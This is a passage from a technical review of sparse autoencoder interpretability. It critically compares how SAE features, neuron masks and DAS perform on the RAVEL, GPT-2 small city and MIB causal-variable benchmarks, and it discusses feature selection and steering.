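The SAE also did not make failures easier to predict. A classifier using the 100 strongest features ranked a random failure above a random success 92.7% of the time, and one using the raw 768 coordinates did so 92.9% of the time.

The intervention removed one feature at one layer, so the whole group of features that respond to "keys" could still be causing the failures together, or the damage could happen earlier in the model. Removing the group would be a natural next test.

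*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions and ordinary text, then keeping the features that differ most. Ma and colleagues did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, taking the top 100 features each time.

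They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, although the text contained no reasoning. For features that did not, they had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature responds to and write counterexamples. Some were non-reasoning passages that activated the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine written in the style of someone thinking aloud. Others were paraphrases of real reasoning that barely activated it. None of the 248 features they examined this way met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

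The definition is strict, and a language model helped apply it. The experiments also mostly test what activates a feature. A feature that responds to the word "wait" might still do something important in the model, and finding out would require intervening on the feature.

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose that on reasoning text the activation vector contains a cue of strength $a$ in one fixed direction, plus a part that varies with the wording of the reasoning. This second part has typical length $b$ and is spread randomly over $k-1$ other directions. Even if the dictionary contains all $k$ directions exactly, the sparsity penalty shrinks the strength of each by $\lambda/2$ and sets any strength below $\lambda/2$ to zero.

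With $a = b = 1$, $k - 1 = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8. The spread-out part has a typical strength of only $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ in each direction, below the cutoff of 0.2, so almost all of it disappears. By their bound, at most about 5% of its squared length survives. The code then contains the cue and very little of the rest, so a search for features that distinguish reasoning from other text will find the cue.

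The argument applies less to a variable like the continent, which probably has a fairly stable direction for each value. For cities, the closest equivalent of a cue is the city's identity, because the classifier could use features for single cities as a lookup table from city to continent. Testing the chosen features on new cities, as one of RAVEL's two settings does, would show whether this is happening.

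Features could also be chosen by comparing their decoder directions with a direction that DAS has learned for the continent and keeping the closest matches. But because an SAE has separate encoder and decoder weights, a feature's decoder direction can match almost exactly even if the encoder never turns the feature on when the continent is present. This kind of mismatch occurs in toy models whose true directions are known. In a swap, such a feature is zero on both the base and the source prompt, so copying its value changes nothing. Adding its direction by hand could still change the model's answer, which would make the feature look like a good choice.

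### Learned binary masks

A learned mask chooses features by the outcome of the swaps themselves. Each feature $i$ gets a trainable number $m_i$, and training uses a soft version of the swap, in which each feature takes a blend of its base value and its source value:

$$f = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big) \odot f^b + \sigma(m/T) \odot f^s$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $T$ is a temperature that the experimenter lowers during training. A feature keeps its base value if its gate $\sigma(m_i/T)$ is 0 and takes its source value if the gate is 1. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the same one used to train DAS, the cross-entropy against the answer that a correct swap would produce. Training adjusts only $m$ and leaves the language model and the SAE fixed.

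The gate uses a temperature because gradient descent can't train a gate that is always exactly 0 or 1. With $m_i = 0.5$, the gate is 0.51 at a temperature of 10, 0.62 at a temperature of 1, and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. Early in training, the temperature is high, so every feature is partly swapped and the effect changes smoothly with $m_i$. By the end, the temperature is low, and the sign of $m_i$ mostly determines whether the feature is in the set.

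Huang and colleagues used masks only on neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger trained them on SAE features as well, and Mueller and colleagues did the same in MIB. This puts neurons and SAE features on equal terms as far as supervision goes, since the same kind of mask learns from the same swaps. The settings differ a good deal between the three studies:

| Study | What the mask selects from | Temperature, start to end | Learning rate | Sparsity penalty |
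|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Neurons | 0.01 to 0.0000001 | not reported | L1, best near 0.001 |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | Neurons, SAE features, DAS directions | 10 to 0.1 | 0.001 | none |
| Mueller and colleagues | Neurons, principal components, SAE features | 1.0 to 0.01 | 0.01 (1.0 for indirect objects) | none |

Huang and colleagues start at a temperature so low that a gate is within 0.01% of fully on or off once $m_i$ is 0.1 away from zero. Chaudhary and Geiger start at a high temperature, so their features are only partly swapped for much of training. A partly swapped code, such as one between the codes for Paris and Tokyo, is an unusual input for the model, and a mask that works well on such codes may work less well once the gates are fully on or off.

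The penalty matters most when the loss measures only whether the target attribute changes. If every training example has the form "Paris is in the continent of", with "Asia" as the right answer, a mask that swaps every feature does very well, because it turns Paris into Tokyo. Huang and colleagues train their basic mask with this objective and add a term $\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$ to keep the set of features small. The term pulls $m_i$ towards zero, where the gate is half open, and a final threshold keeps only the features whose gates are almost fully on.

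Their multi-task version, like that of DAS, also trains the mask on questions whose answers should stay the same:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Disentangle}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}} + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A} \setminus \{A\}|} \sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}(A^*)$$

With the added questions, swapping every feature no longer works, so training pushes the mask to leave out any feature that carries another attribute, such as the language. Huang and colleagues found that this version usually did best with no sparsity penalty, since the added questions already discourage large sets of features. Adding the questions raised the average Disentangle score of neuron masks by 1.5 points on new entities, such as new cities, and by 4.1 points on new prompts.

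Neither Chaudhary and Geiger nor Mueller and colleagues use a separate penalty term, but their training data has the same effect. When Chaudhary and Geiger train a mask for "country", the data include continent questions whose correct answer is the base city's continent. In MIB's city task, half of the base prompts ask about an attribute that the swap shouldn't change. The lack of a penalty is therefore less of a problem here than for a mask trained only to change answers.

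A mask can still fit its training data too closely. Chaudhary and Geiger had only 40 cities left after removing those that GPT-2 small didn't know or that took more than one token. They split pairs of these cities between training and testing, so the test pairs combine cities that also appear in training. They did this to give SAEs the best chance, but a good score wouldn't show that the chosen features work for other cities.

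Training a mask also takes more compute than training a classifier, because every update runs the language model and passes gradients back through it. Huang and colleagues report about 35 seconds per 1,000 training swaps on one GPU for Llama 2 7B. Chaudhary and Geiger needed about an hour per mask for GPT-2, a much smaller model.

None of the three studies runs both a classifier and a mask on the same SAE, so they don't show how much the choice between them affects the SAE's score.

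### Forty updates for thousands of switches

Training a mask means setting one switch per feature, and some of the training runs are short. In MIB, the number of updates follows from the number of training pairs, the number of passes through them (epochs) and the batch size:

| Task and model in MIB | Training pairs | Epochs | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, all models | about 300 | 8 | 64 | about 40 |
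| Two-digit addition | about 30,000 | 1 | 256 | about 120 |
| City attributes, Llama 3.1 8B | about 30,000 | 1 | 128 | about 235 |
| Science questions, Gemma 2 2B | about 9,000 | 2 | 48 | about 375 |
| Science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | about 9,000 | 1 | 16 | about 560 |
| City attributes, Gemma 2 2B | about 30,000 | 1 | 32 | about 940 |

Chaudhary and Geiger train each mask with about 1,400 updates, using 1,120 training swaps in batches of 16 for 20 epochs. On MIB's multiple-choice task, a mask over a dictionary the size of the one in RAVEL would get 40 updates to learn 16,384 entries, one per feature.

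Forty updates can be enough to open or close a gate. Suppose each $m_i$ starts at zero and the optimiser moves it by about the learning rate at every step, as Adam does. With MIB's learning rate of 0.01, five steps in the same direction take $m_i$ to 0.05, and at the final temperature of 0.01 the gate is then 99% open. With Chaudhary and Geiger's smaller learning rate and higher final temperature, this would take about 500 steps in the same direction. In a short run, a few noisy updates can therefore decide whether a feature is included in the set.

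This affects SAE features more than neurons. The gradient that moves a feature's switch is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_i} = \frac{1}{T}\,\sigma'\!\left(\frac{m_i}{T}\right)\big(f^s_i - f^b_i\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}$$

and the factor $f^s_i - f^b_i$ is zero whenever the feature is inactive on both prompts. Most SAE features are inactive on most prompts. A feature that is active in one pair out of a hundred gets its evidence from about three of the 300 multiple-choice pairs, however many times training repeats them. A neuron almost always has different values on the two prompts, so every pair says something about every neuron's switch.

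A feature that is never active in the training pairs receives no gradient. If its switch started at zero, its gate stays at one half, so whether the feature is in the set depends on how the experimenter rounds. This matters only if a test prompt activates the feature.

Short training could lower an SAE's score by leaving out features that hold rare values of the variable, which reduces Cause, or by including irrelevant features, which reduces Isolation. The effect should be largest for variables with many values. In the multiple-choice task, the position of the right answer has only four values, so its features may appear often enough to learn from. "Country" has many more values, but the city task also has about 100 times as many training pairs.

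None of the three studies measures this effect. Chaudhary and Geiger plot the accuracy and loss of their masks during training, but report only one training length and one amount of data. Mueller and colleagues say they didn't search exhaustively for good settings for any method, and that there is probably room for improvement on all of their tasks.

If SAE features trailed neurons in MIB mainly because the mask gets too few updates, the gap should shrink when the mask trains for longer. Averaged over layers, the gap is about as wide on the science questions as on the multiple-choice task, although masks get roughly ten times as many updates on the science questions. This is only suggestive evidence against that explanation, because the tasks differ in other ways. A direct test would train masks over neurons and over SAE features on the same task for increasing numbers of updates, and check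 whether the SAE's score keeps rising after the neurons' score has levelled off.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

A third way to choose features is to change each one and see how the model's text changes. This matters for steering a model's output towards a concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. They score each feature for both roles and find that few features score highly on both. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with supervised methods.

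Researchers have long disagreed about whether SAEs are useful for steering. Simple baselines beat SAEs in *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, and Mueller and colleagues cite that result as agreeing with their own. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* (2026) reports the opposite. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's finding suggests that part of the disagreement may come from which features people steer with, since picking features by the text that activates them will often miss the ones that affect the output.

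Steering results are much weaker evidence about whether a feature holds a variable. A feature whose direction only makes the word "Asia" more likely would work very well for steering towards Asia. It would also make the model more likely to write "Asia" when asked what people in Paris speak, which is the kind of error Isolation is meant to detect. Ma and colleagues make a similar point about a feature that responds to "wait". Amplifying it can make the model write "wait" more often and change the style of what follows, even if the feature doesn't represent reflection.

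Choosing features by their effect on the output can also miss the right ones. In "Paris is in the continent of", the word after "Paris" is "is", whatever continent Paris is in. A feature that represents the continent at the token "Paris" may therefore have no visible effect on the next word, and affect the output only several tokens later, when the model names the continent. A score based only on the next-word prediction could discard this feature.

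Steering strength is a further problem, because a strength chosen by hand can push the model into states it never reaches by itself. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its three top-ranked "reasoning" features, adding twice the feature's highest observed activation. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% before steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% after it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. GPQA questions have four options, so the first two of these scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing. A drop like that shows that steering damaged the model's ability to answer, but it isn't evidence that the features take part in reasoning.

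Chaudhary and Geiger distinguish steering, which is meant to control a model, from their experiments, which are meant to find out how the model builds and uses its representations. A feature may be good for one purpose and useless for the other.

An experimenter could combine the two approaches by swapping one feature at a time, using its real value from a source prompt, and ranking the features by how much each swap changes the answer. Circuit studies do something similar, but use gradients to approximate the effect of each swap. This ranking can miss features that hold a variable together. For example, if Paris has a Europe feature and Tokyo has an Asia feature, swapping either one alone may not change the answer, so both could rank low even though swapping the pair would change it. Training a mask avoids this problem because it adjusts the switches for all the features together.

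## Separating facts about one entity in Llama 2 and GPT-2 small

Two studies from 2024 were the first to compare SAE features, neurons and DAS on swaps of this kind. Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL benchmark and ran it on Llama 2 7B, with an SAE they trained themselves. Chaudhary and Geiger then used two of RAVEL's questions about cities to test four SAEs, released by other researchers, on GPT-2 small, a much weaker model from 2019. SAE features did not do better than neurons overall in either study. This result is hard to interpret because the neurons themselves often scored close to what an experimenter could get without separating any facts.

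### Five kinds of entity

RAVEL covers five types of entity. The dataset is larger than the table suggests (it has 3,552 cities, for example), but Huang and colleagues kept only the entities and prompt templates on which Llama 2 7B did best, because a swap can't show where a model stores a fact it hasn't learned.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities kept | Templates kept | Llama 2 7B's accuracy |
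|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 800 | 90 | 97.1% |
| Nobel laureates | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 600 | 60 | 94.3% |
| Verbs | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 600 | 40 | 95.1% |
| Physical objects | category, colour, size, texture | 400 | 40 | 94.3% |
| Occupations | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 400 | 30 | 96.4% |

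A city's attributes are related in different ways. Its country determines its continent, but not the reverse, and its time zone is a strong hint about its country. Latitude and longitude are largely unrelated, but both are the same kind of number. The prompts include plain sentences and JSON fragments, with or without worked examples. Source prompts can also be Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity without prompting for any of its attributes.

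The Entity setting splits the data by entity, with half of the entities in training, a quarter in development and a quarter in the test, and uses the same templates in all three. The experimenter therefore has to find the continent features using some cities and then swap them between others. The Context setting splits the data by template and keeps the same entities throughout.

The Entity setting is close to impossible for some attributes. Each verb has its own past tense, so a classifier trained on other verbs was never given the right answer for a new one. Huang and colleagues' linear classifiers therefore got 0% of new verbs right, and they got 1% of new laureates' birth years right. A low score on attributes like these is weak evidence about the method.

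### Scores on Llama 2 7B

Huang and colleagues made their swaps at the last token of the entity's name, in layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other types. For each entity type, they trained an SAE on the model's vectors at that token and layer, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity from the training set. One pass over this data provides about six vectors for each of the SAE's 16,384 features. Public SAEs usually train on far more data. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used about 400 million tokens for each of its GPT-2 small SAEs. The RAVEL SAEs did have the advantage that all of their training text concerned the right kind of entity.

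The table gives Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | Labels used to find the features | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vector swap | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | attribute values, for selection only | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | attribute values, for selection only | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
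| Neuron mask | outputs after swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neuron mask, multi-task | outputs after swaps | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | outputs after swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | outputs after swaps | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal prevents a linear classifier from recovering the attribute. Methods tend to score higher when their training more closely resembles the test. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude that methods that learn their features without supervision struggle.

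The full-vector swap scores 40.5%, while a swap that always produced the source's answer would score 50%. Its Cause and Isolation scores must add up to 81%, so its Cause score is at most 81%, and the model fails to give the source's answer in at least 19% of cases. Some of these failures are ordinary mistakes by the model. In others, later layers may rely on information that has already moved to another token or was never at this one. Mueller and colleagues, who reused the city questions in MIB, also found that a full-vector swap of "country" in Gemma 2 2B scores around or below 50%.

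Huang and colleagues don't report the score of an edit that changes nothing, but their data allow an estimate. Llama 2 7B answers about 95% of the filtered prompts correctly, so an empty edit would get about 95% on Isolation and close to 0% on Cause. These average to roughly 48% on Disentangle, plus a little for pairs of entities that already share the value. The SAE scores 48.6% and 46.8%, and the plain neuron mask scores 52.2% and 49.8%. Only DAS scores well above the empty edit. The SAE is therefore three or four points behind neurons, but both methods have weak average scores.

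That deficit also varies a great deal by entity type. These are the scores for SAE features and the plain neuron mask:

| Entity type | SAE, Entity | Neurons, Entity | SAE, Context | Neurons, Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 52.8 | 56.8 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| Nobel laureates | 48.2 | 57.8 | 42.0 | 56.0 |
| Verbs | 48.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 42.0 |
| Physical objects | 52.7 | 54.4 | 54.9 | 57.5 |
| Occupations | 41.1 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 41.7 |

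SAE features score higher than the neuron mask on verbs in both settings. In the Context setting, nearly all of the gap comes from Nobel laureates, and excluding them, both methods average about 48%.

On new laureates, neither method changed the birth year even 1% of the time, but the SAE swap damaged more of the model's other answers. The neuron mask changed the birth year 0.3% of the time and left the other answers correct 98.6% of the time. The SAE swap changed it 0.7% of the time and left the other answers correct only 80.1% of the time. The damage could come from dropping the SAE's reconstruction error, as Huang and colleagues' swap does. The classifier may also have picked features that carry other facts about the laureate.

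### Cities, one attribute at a time

These scores on new cities, again with the plain neuron mask, show what makes up the SAE's average score.

| Attribute | SAE, Cause | SAE, Isolation | Neurons, Cause | Neurons, Isolation | Multi-task DAS, Cause | Multi-task DAS, Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 65.9 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 70.6 | 44.8 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
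| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 54.3 | 42.9 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 17.4 | 92.1 | 59.8 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 21.2 | 93.3 | 57.0 | 44.9 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 13.6 | 91.1 | 54.0 | 72.2 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Average | 23.7 | 81.9 | 61.0 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

On average, swapping the SAE features left the other attributes unchanged 81.9% of the time but changed the target attribute only 23.7% of the time. Swapping neurons changed the target more often, but it also changed the other attributes about half the time. Multi-task DAS, the best method on the benchmark, left the other attributes unchanged about 90% of the time. It changed the target more than twice as often as the SAE, but still in only 57% of swaps.

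The SAE's high Isolation score is weak evidence that its features are cleanly separated. The average of its two scores is 48.9% for continent and 48.4% for language. Llama 2 7B answers 97.1% of the city prompts correctly, so making no edit would give an average of about 48.6%, which is about the same as the SAE's result on these two attributes.

Huang and colleagues kept the set size with the best Disentangle score, which probably contributes to this. If no size separates the attribute, a small set that changes almost nothing scores about the same as a large set that changes almost everything, and chance can decide between them. Five of the six city attributes ended up with sets that changed little. The sixth, country, ended up with features that changed the country 70% of the time and disturbed the other attributes in most cases.

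On cities, the SAE falls behind the plain neuron mask mainly on continent (49% against 68%) and time zone (52% against 63%). These may be the same failure, because most time-zone answers begin with a region, as in "Asia/Shanghai" or "America/Chicago". The SAE beats the plain mask on latitude (55% against 52%) and longitude (57% against 51%), and it roughly matches the multi-task mask on longitude.

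No method separated all the attributes. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, country with language and latitude with longitude, although they train on different objectives. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama 2's own representations entangle these attributes. Language and continent, however, could be separated. Failing to separate latitude from longitude is therefore weaker evidence against an SAE than failing to separate language from continent, because DAS also has trouble with the first pair.

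SAE features have scored higher on Cause in a later version of the benchmark. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, replaced RAVEL's classifier with the multi-task mask and used Google's Gemma 2 2B. It kept three attributes each for cities and laureates, leaving out those with numerical answers. Chanin (2026) used this version in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* to test an SAE with about 65,000 features. The SAE had a Disentangle score of 70.6% and a Cause score of 67.6%, which implies an Isolation score of about 74%. A combination of DAS and a mask reached 87% in Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

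These results show that an SAE can change an attribute in two thirds of swaps instead of a quarter, but not how much the mask helped, because the model, the dictionary and the attributes changed along with the selection method. Chanin also repeated the measurement with five random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points for the Disentangle score and 1.9 points for the Cause score. Chanin calculates that two SAEs must differ by about 7.5 points on Cause for a single run of each to distinguish them.

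Karvonen and colleagues found that adding the reconstruction error back often lowered the Disentangle score by about two points and lowered the Cause score as well, so they left the error out. This fits the expectation that the error carries some of the base entity's attributes and works against the swap.

### Four public dictionaries for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger removed a weakness of the 2024 RAVEL comparison by training the same kind of mask over neurons, DAS directions and SAE features. They asked only about a city's country and continent. GPT-2 small needed examples even for these questions, so every prompt began with five, such as "Beijing is a city in the country of China."

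Pairing each of the 40 cities that passed the filter with all 40, including itself, gives 1,600 swaps for "country" and 1,600 for "continent". Training used 70% of the swaps, validation 10% and testing 20%, so each attribute has 320 test swaps.

The four SAEs differ mainly in what they learned to do:

- Joseph Bloom's SAE, from Bloom's post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), uses the standard loss. After someone pointed out an error in the part of the training code meant to revive features that never activate, Bloom investigated it and judged the resulting SAEs still quite good.
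- OpenAI's SAE comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Its rule of keeping only the $k$ strongest features fixes the sparsity directly, so training can concentrate on reconstruction without shrinking the features that remain.
- Two SAEs from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, learn to preserve the model's output. Researchers call this end-to-end (e2e) training. One of them also learns to preserve the activations in later layers, marked "ds" for downstream.

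The Apollo SAEs address a problem with reconstruction error as a training target: a direction can matter a great deal for squared distance and very little for what the model does. Braun and colleagues therefore feed the SAE's output $\hat{x}$ into the rest of the model and compare the model's predictions $\hat{y}$ with its original predictions $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

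The KL divergence measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. Nothing in this loss compares $\hat{x}$ with $x$, although Chaudhary and Geiger describe the output term as an addition to the standard loss. An SAE trained this way could reach the right output by a route the original model doesn't take. To discourage that, the downstream version adds a penalty for changing the activations $a^{(k)}$ in the layers after the SAE's layer $l$, out of $L$ layers in total:

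$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \big\lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \big\rVert_2^2$$

In Braun and colleagues' own tests, end-to-end SAEs worsened GPT-2 small's predictions less than half as much as standard SAEs with the same number of active features. If standard SAEs fail to hold variables because they use their features for directions that don't affect the model's behaviour, end-to-end SAEs should do better on the city questions.

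### Results at layer 1

With only two attributes, the Isolation score for a "country" mask depends only on whether the continent stays unchanged. All numbers in the table are percentages except the reconstruction error, which is a mean squared distance. The last column is how often the model answers correctly from the SAE's reconstruction, with no swap.

| Swapping "country" | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle | Swapped | Active but not swapped | Reconstruction error | Correct without a swap |
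|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 89 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 76 | 24 | 0 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 152 | 95 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 551 | 56 |
| Apollo SAE, e2e | 84 | 24 | 54 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2,245 | 67 |
| Apollo SAE, e2e+ds | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2,130 | 1 |

For "continent", the roles are reversed, and the country should stay as it was.

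| Swapping "continent" | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle | Swapped | Active but not swapped | Reconstruction error | Correct without a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 48 | 97 | 72 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 | 99 | 96 | 21 | 79 | 0 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 49 | 97 | 73 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 158 | 95 |
| Bloom SAE | 37 | 52 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 516 | 47 |
| Apollo SAE, e2e | 24 | 81 | 52 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2,307 | 35 |
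| Apollo SAE, e2e+ds | 32 | 82 | 57 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2,123 | 0 |

The Apollo reconstruction errors in the second table come from the layer-by-layer appendix, because the paper's main table repeats the layer 5 values where these errors should be.

DAS separates the two facts almost completely. The OpenAI SAE scores one or two points above neurons, though it falls slightly behind them at layer 5. The other three SAEs score well below neurons, and end-to-end training brings no visible benefit. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the OpenAI SAE can match the neuron baseline but not exceed it, and that none of the SAEs comes near DAS.

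### What the neuron masks do

The neuron mask for changing the country swaps 89% of the neurons. The country changes almost every time, but the continent stays the same less than half the time. The mask for changing the continent swaps 12% of the neurons. The country almost always stays the same, but the continent changes to the source's less than half the time. These masks look suspicious because the first seems to change nearly everything and the second nearly nothing.

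Such masks can score above 50% here because many pairs of cities share a continent. Let $p$ be the percentage of test pairs that do. Replacing the whole vector always gives the source's country, and it leaves the continent correct whenever the two cities share one. On the continent swap, changing nothing always keeps the country, and the continent is again correct whenever the cities share one. Both edits therefore get the same score:

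$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \frac{100 + p}{2}$$

The neuron masks' two continent accuracies, 46% and 48%, are then both estimates of $p$. With $p = 47$, the formula gives about 73%, and the neurons scored 71% and 72%. Chaudhary and Geiger don't report $p$, but a value near 47 is plausible. For example, if 24 of the 40 cities were in Europe, 12 in North America and 4 in Asia, 46% of the pairs would share a continent.

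The paper does include such a check. Its plot of scores by layer has dotted lines for an empty intervention, though neither the text nor the tables give their values. By the arithmetic above, the line for "continent" should be near 73%. The line for "country" is less informative because an empty intervention gets the country right only when both cities are in the same country, so it scores lower. For "country", the more relevant trivial baseline is a full-vector swap, which the paper doesn't report.

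The evidence that the neuron masks are trivial is their accuracies, which are almost exactly what a trivial edit would give. The number of neurons swapped is not enough to show this, since DAS also swaps 76% of its dimensions for country and 21% for continent, and it scores 94% and 96%. With only two attributes to keep apart, the other information in the vector can go on either side of the split without affecting the score. A trivial edit could not reach DAS's scores. If 47% of the pairs share a continent and DAS gets all of those right, its 93% Isolation on the country swap means that it also gets about 87% of the remaining pairs right.

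The neuron masks might still separate the facts for some cities and damage the answers for others, with the errors happening to cancel. This is unlikely, since the neuron masks at layer 5 produce the same pattern, with continent accuracies of 49% and 46%. Scoring only pairs of cities from different continents would settle the question. On those pairs, a full-vector swap never preserves the continent and an empty edit never changes it, so a trivial mask would score 50%.

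The OpenAI SAE shows the same pattern as the neurons, with continent accuracies of 51% and 49% and country accuracies of 95% and 97%. Its masks swap about 70% of the active features for country and about a third for continent. On this reading, the best SAE does match the neurons, but neither set of masks gives good evidence of separating country from continent. The match therefore doesn't show that SAE features are as good a unit as neurons for this purpose. The finding that still holds is that both score more than 20 points below DAS.

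The other three SAEs score below the trivial level, so their swaps must break answers that needed no change. When the e2e Apollo SAE's country features are the target, the continent stays correct in only 24% of swaps. If 47% of pairs share a continent, then at least about half of those pairs went wrong even though the base and the source had the same right answer. The ranking of the SAEs at this layer may therefore reflect how much each one damages the vector more than how well its features match the variables. Chaudhary and Geiger note that the ranking seems to track progress in SAE design, with the top-$k$ SAE first. That SAE also preserves the model's knowledge best at layer 1. The model still answers 95% of the questions from its rebuilt vector there, compared with about half for Bloom's.

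Bloom's SAE scored 45% on the continent swap. An empty mask would score about 73% if the experiment kept the reconstruction error, so the 45% is also stronger evidence that the experiment dropped the error than a comparison with 50% suggests.

### Forty cities and two nested facts

The GPT-2 small study tests on the same 40 cities it trains on, which probably inflates the scores of both DAS and the masks. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 coordinates, and a linear method can usually separate 40 points in a space that large into any grouping. Part of DAS's 94% could therefore be a fit to these particular cities. RAVEL's Entity setting gives some idea of how much new cities might matter: multi-task DAS scored 73.4% there, although on a different model and with six attributes to separate instead of two. If the subspace DAS found does noticeably worse on other cities, the gap between DAS and the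 SAEs could be smaller than it appears.

The sample is also too small to rank methods with similar scores. For a share near one half, 320 swaps give a standard error of almost 3 points, so the OpenAI SAE's lead of one or two points over neurons could easily be due to chance.

Country and continent are a narrow test because a city's country determines its continent. Changing Toronto's country to Japan while leaving its continent as North America creates a combination no real city has. DAS's high scores suggest that GPT-2 small can represent such a combination at layer 1, at least for these cities, so the link between the attributes doesn't account for the SAEs' low scores. But a dictionary with one feature per country, each also pointing partly towards its continent, would fail this test even if it could separate language from latitude. Chaudhary and Geiger propose testing more attributes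 and larger models next.

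## Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on the MIB tasks

MIB, which Mueller and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, tests more variables on larger models. Its causal variable track covers multiple-choice questions, addition, and facts about cities. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections for models far more capable than GPT-2 small. Averaged over layers, masks over neurons scored higher than masks over SAE features for every combination of model and variable on which Mueller and colleagues ran both.

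### Multiple choice: a position and a letter

MIB has two sets of multiple-choice questions. The MCQA questions are about the colours of objects, and each prompt contains the answer. For example, a prompt might include the statement that a box is brown, followed by a question about its colour. ARC has grade-school science questions, which the model has to answer from its own knowledge.

In the proposed account for both sets, the model computes the position of the right option (first, second, third or fourth), then looks up the letter printed at that position and outputs it. The two variables are the answer position and the answer letter.

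In an ordinary question, the right option's position and its letter can't be told apart, because the second option is always B. Mueller and colleagues therefore use some source prompts with random letters in place of A to D. Suppose the base prompt has the usual letters and the fourth option is right, so the model answers "D".

| Source prompt | Source's own answer | Right answer after swapping the position | Right answer after swapping the letter |
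|---|---|---|---|
| Right option second, letters A, B, C, D | B | B | B |
| Right option fourth, letters Q, F, K, T | T | D | T |
| Right option second, letters Q, F, K, T | F | B | F |

When both the position and the letters differ, a position swap should make the model answer "B", which is not the right answer to either prompt. An edit that changes nothing gives "D" in every row, and an edit that carries over the source's answer gives "B", "T" and "F". Each edit matches the expected answer in one of the three rows. Since Mueller and colleagues average over the kinds of source prompt, both edits would score about 33% on answer position.

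The letter is a much easier target because the correct output after an edit is always the source input's answer. Copying the whole vector at a late layer therefore produces the correct output every time. A score for the letter measures whether a method can transfer a variable from one input to another, but not whether it can separate that variable from others.

### The other variables and the models

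For two-digit addition, the variable is the carried 1. The city questions use three of RAVEL's attributes: country, continent and language. For indirect object identification, the proposed variables are the name that occurs twice and its position among the names. A source prompt can change either variable without changing the other.

The benchmark uses four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues focus on combinations of model and task where the model gets at least 75% of the questions right. They ran SAEs only on Gemma and Llama, and not on indirect object identification. That leaves 16 combinations of model, task and variable in which SAE features and neurons can be compared.

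### The two public collections

Training an SAE for every layer of a model is expensive, so most researchers use SAEs that others have released. To reduce this obstacle, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which has SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These SAEs replace ReLU with a function called JumpReLU:

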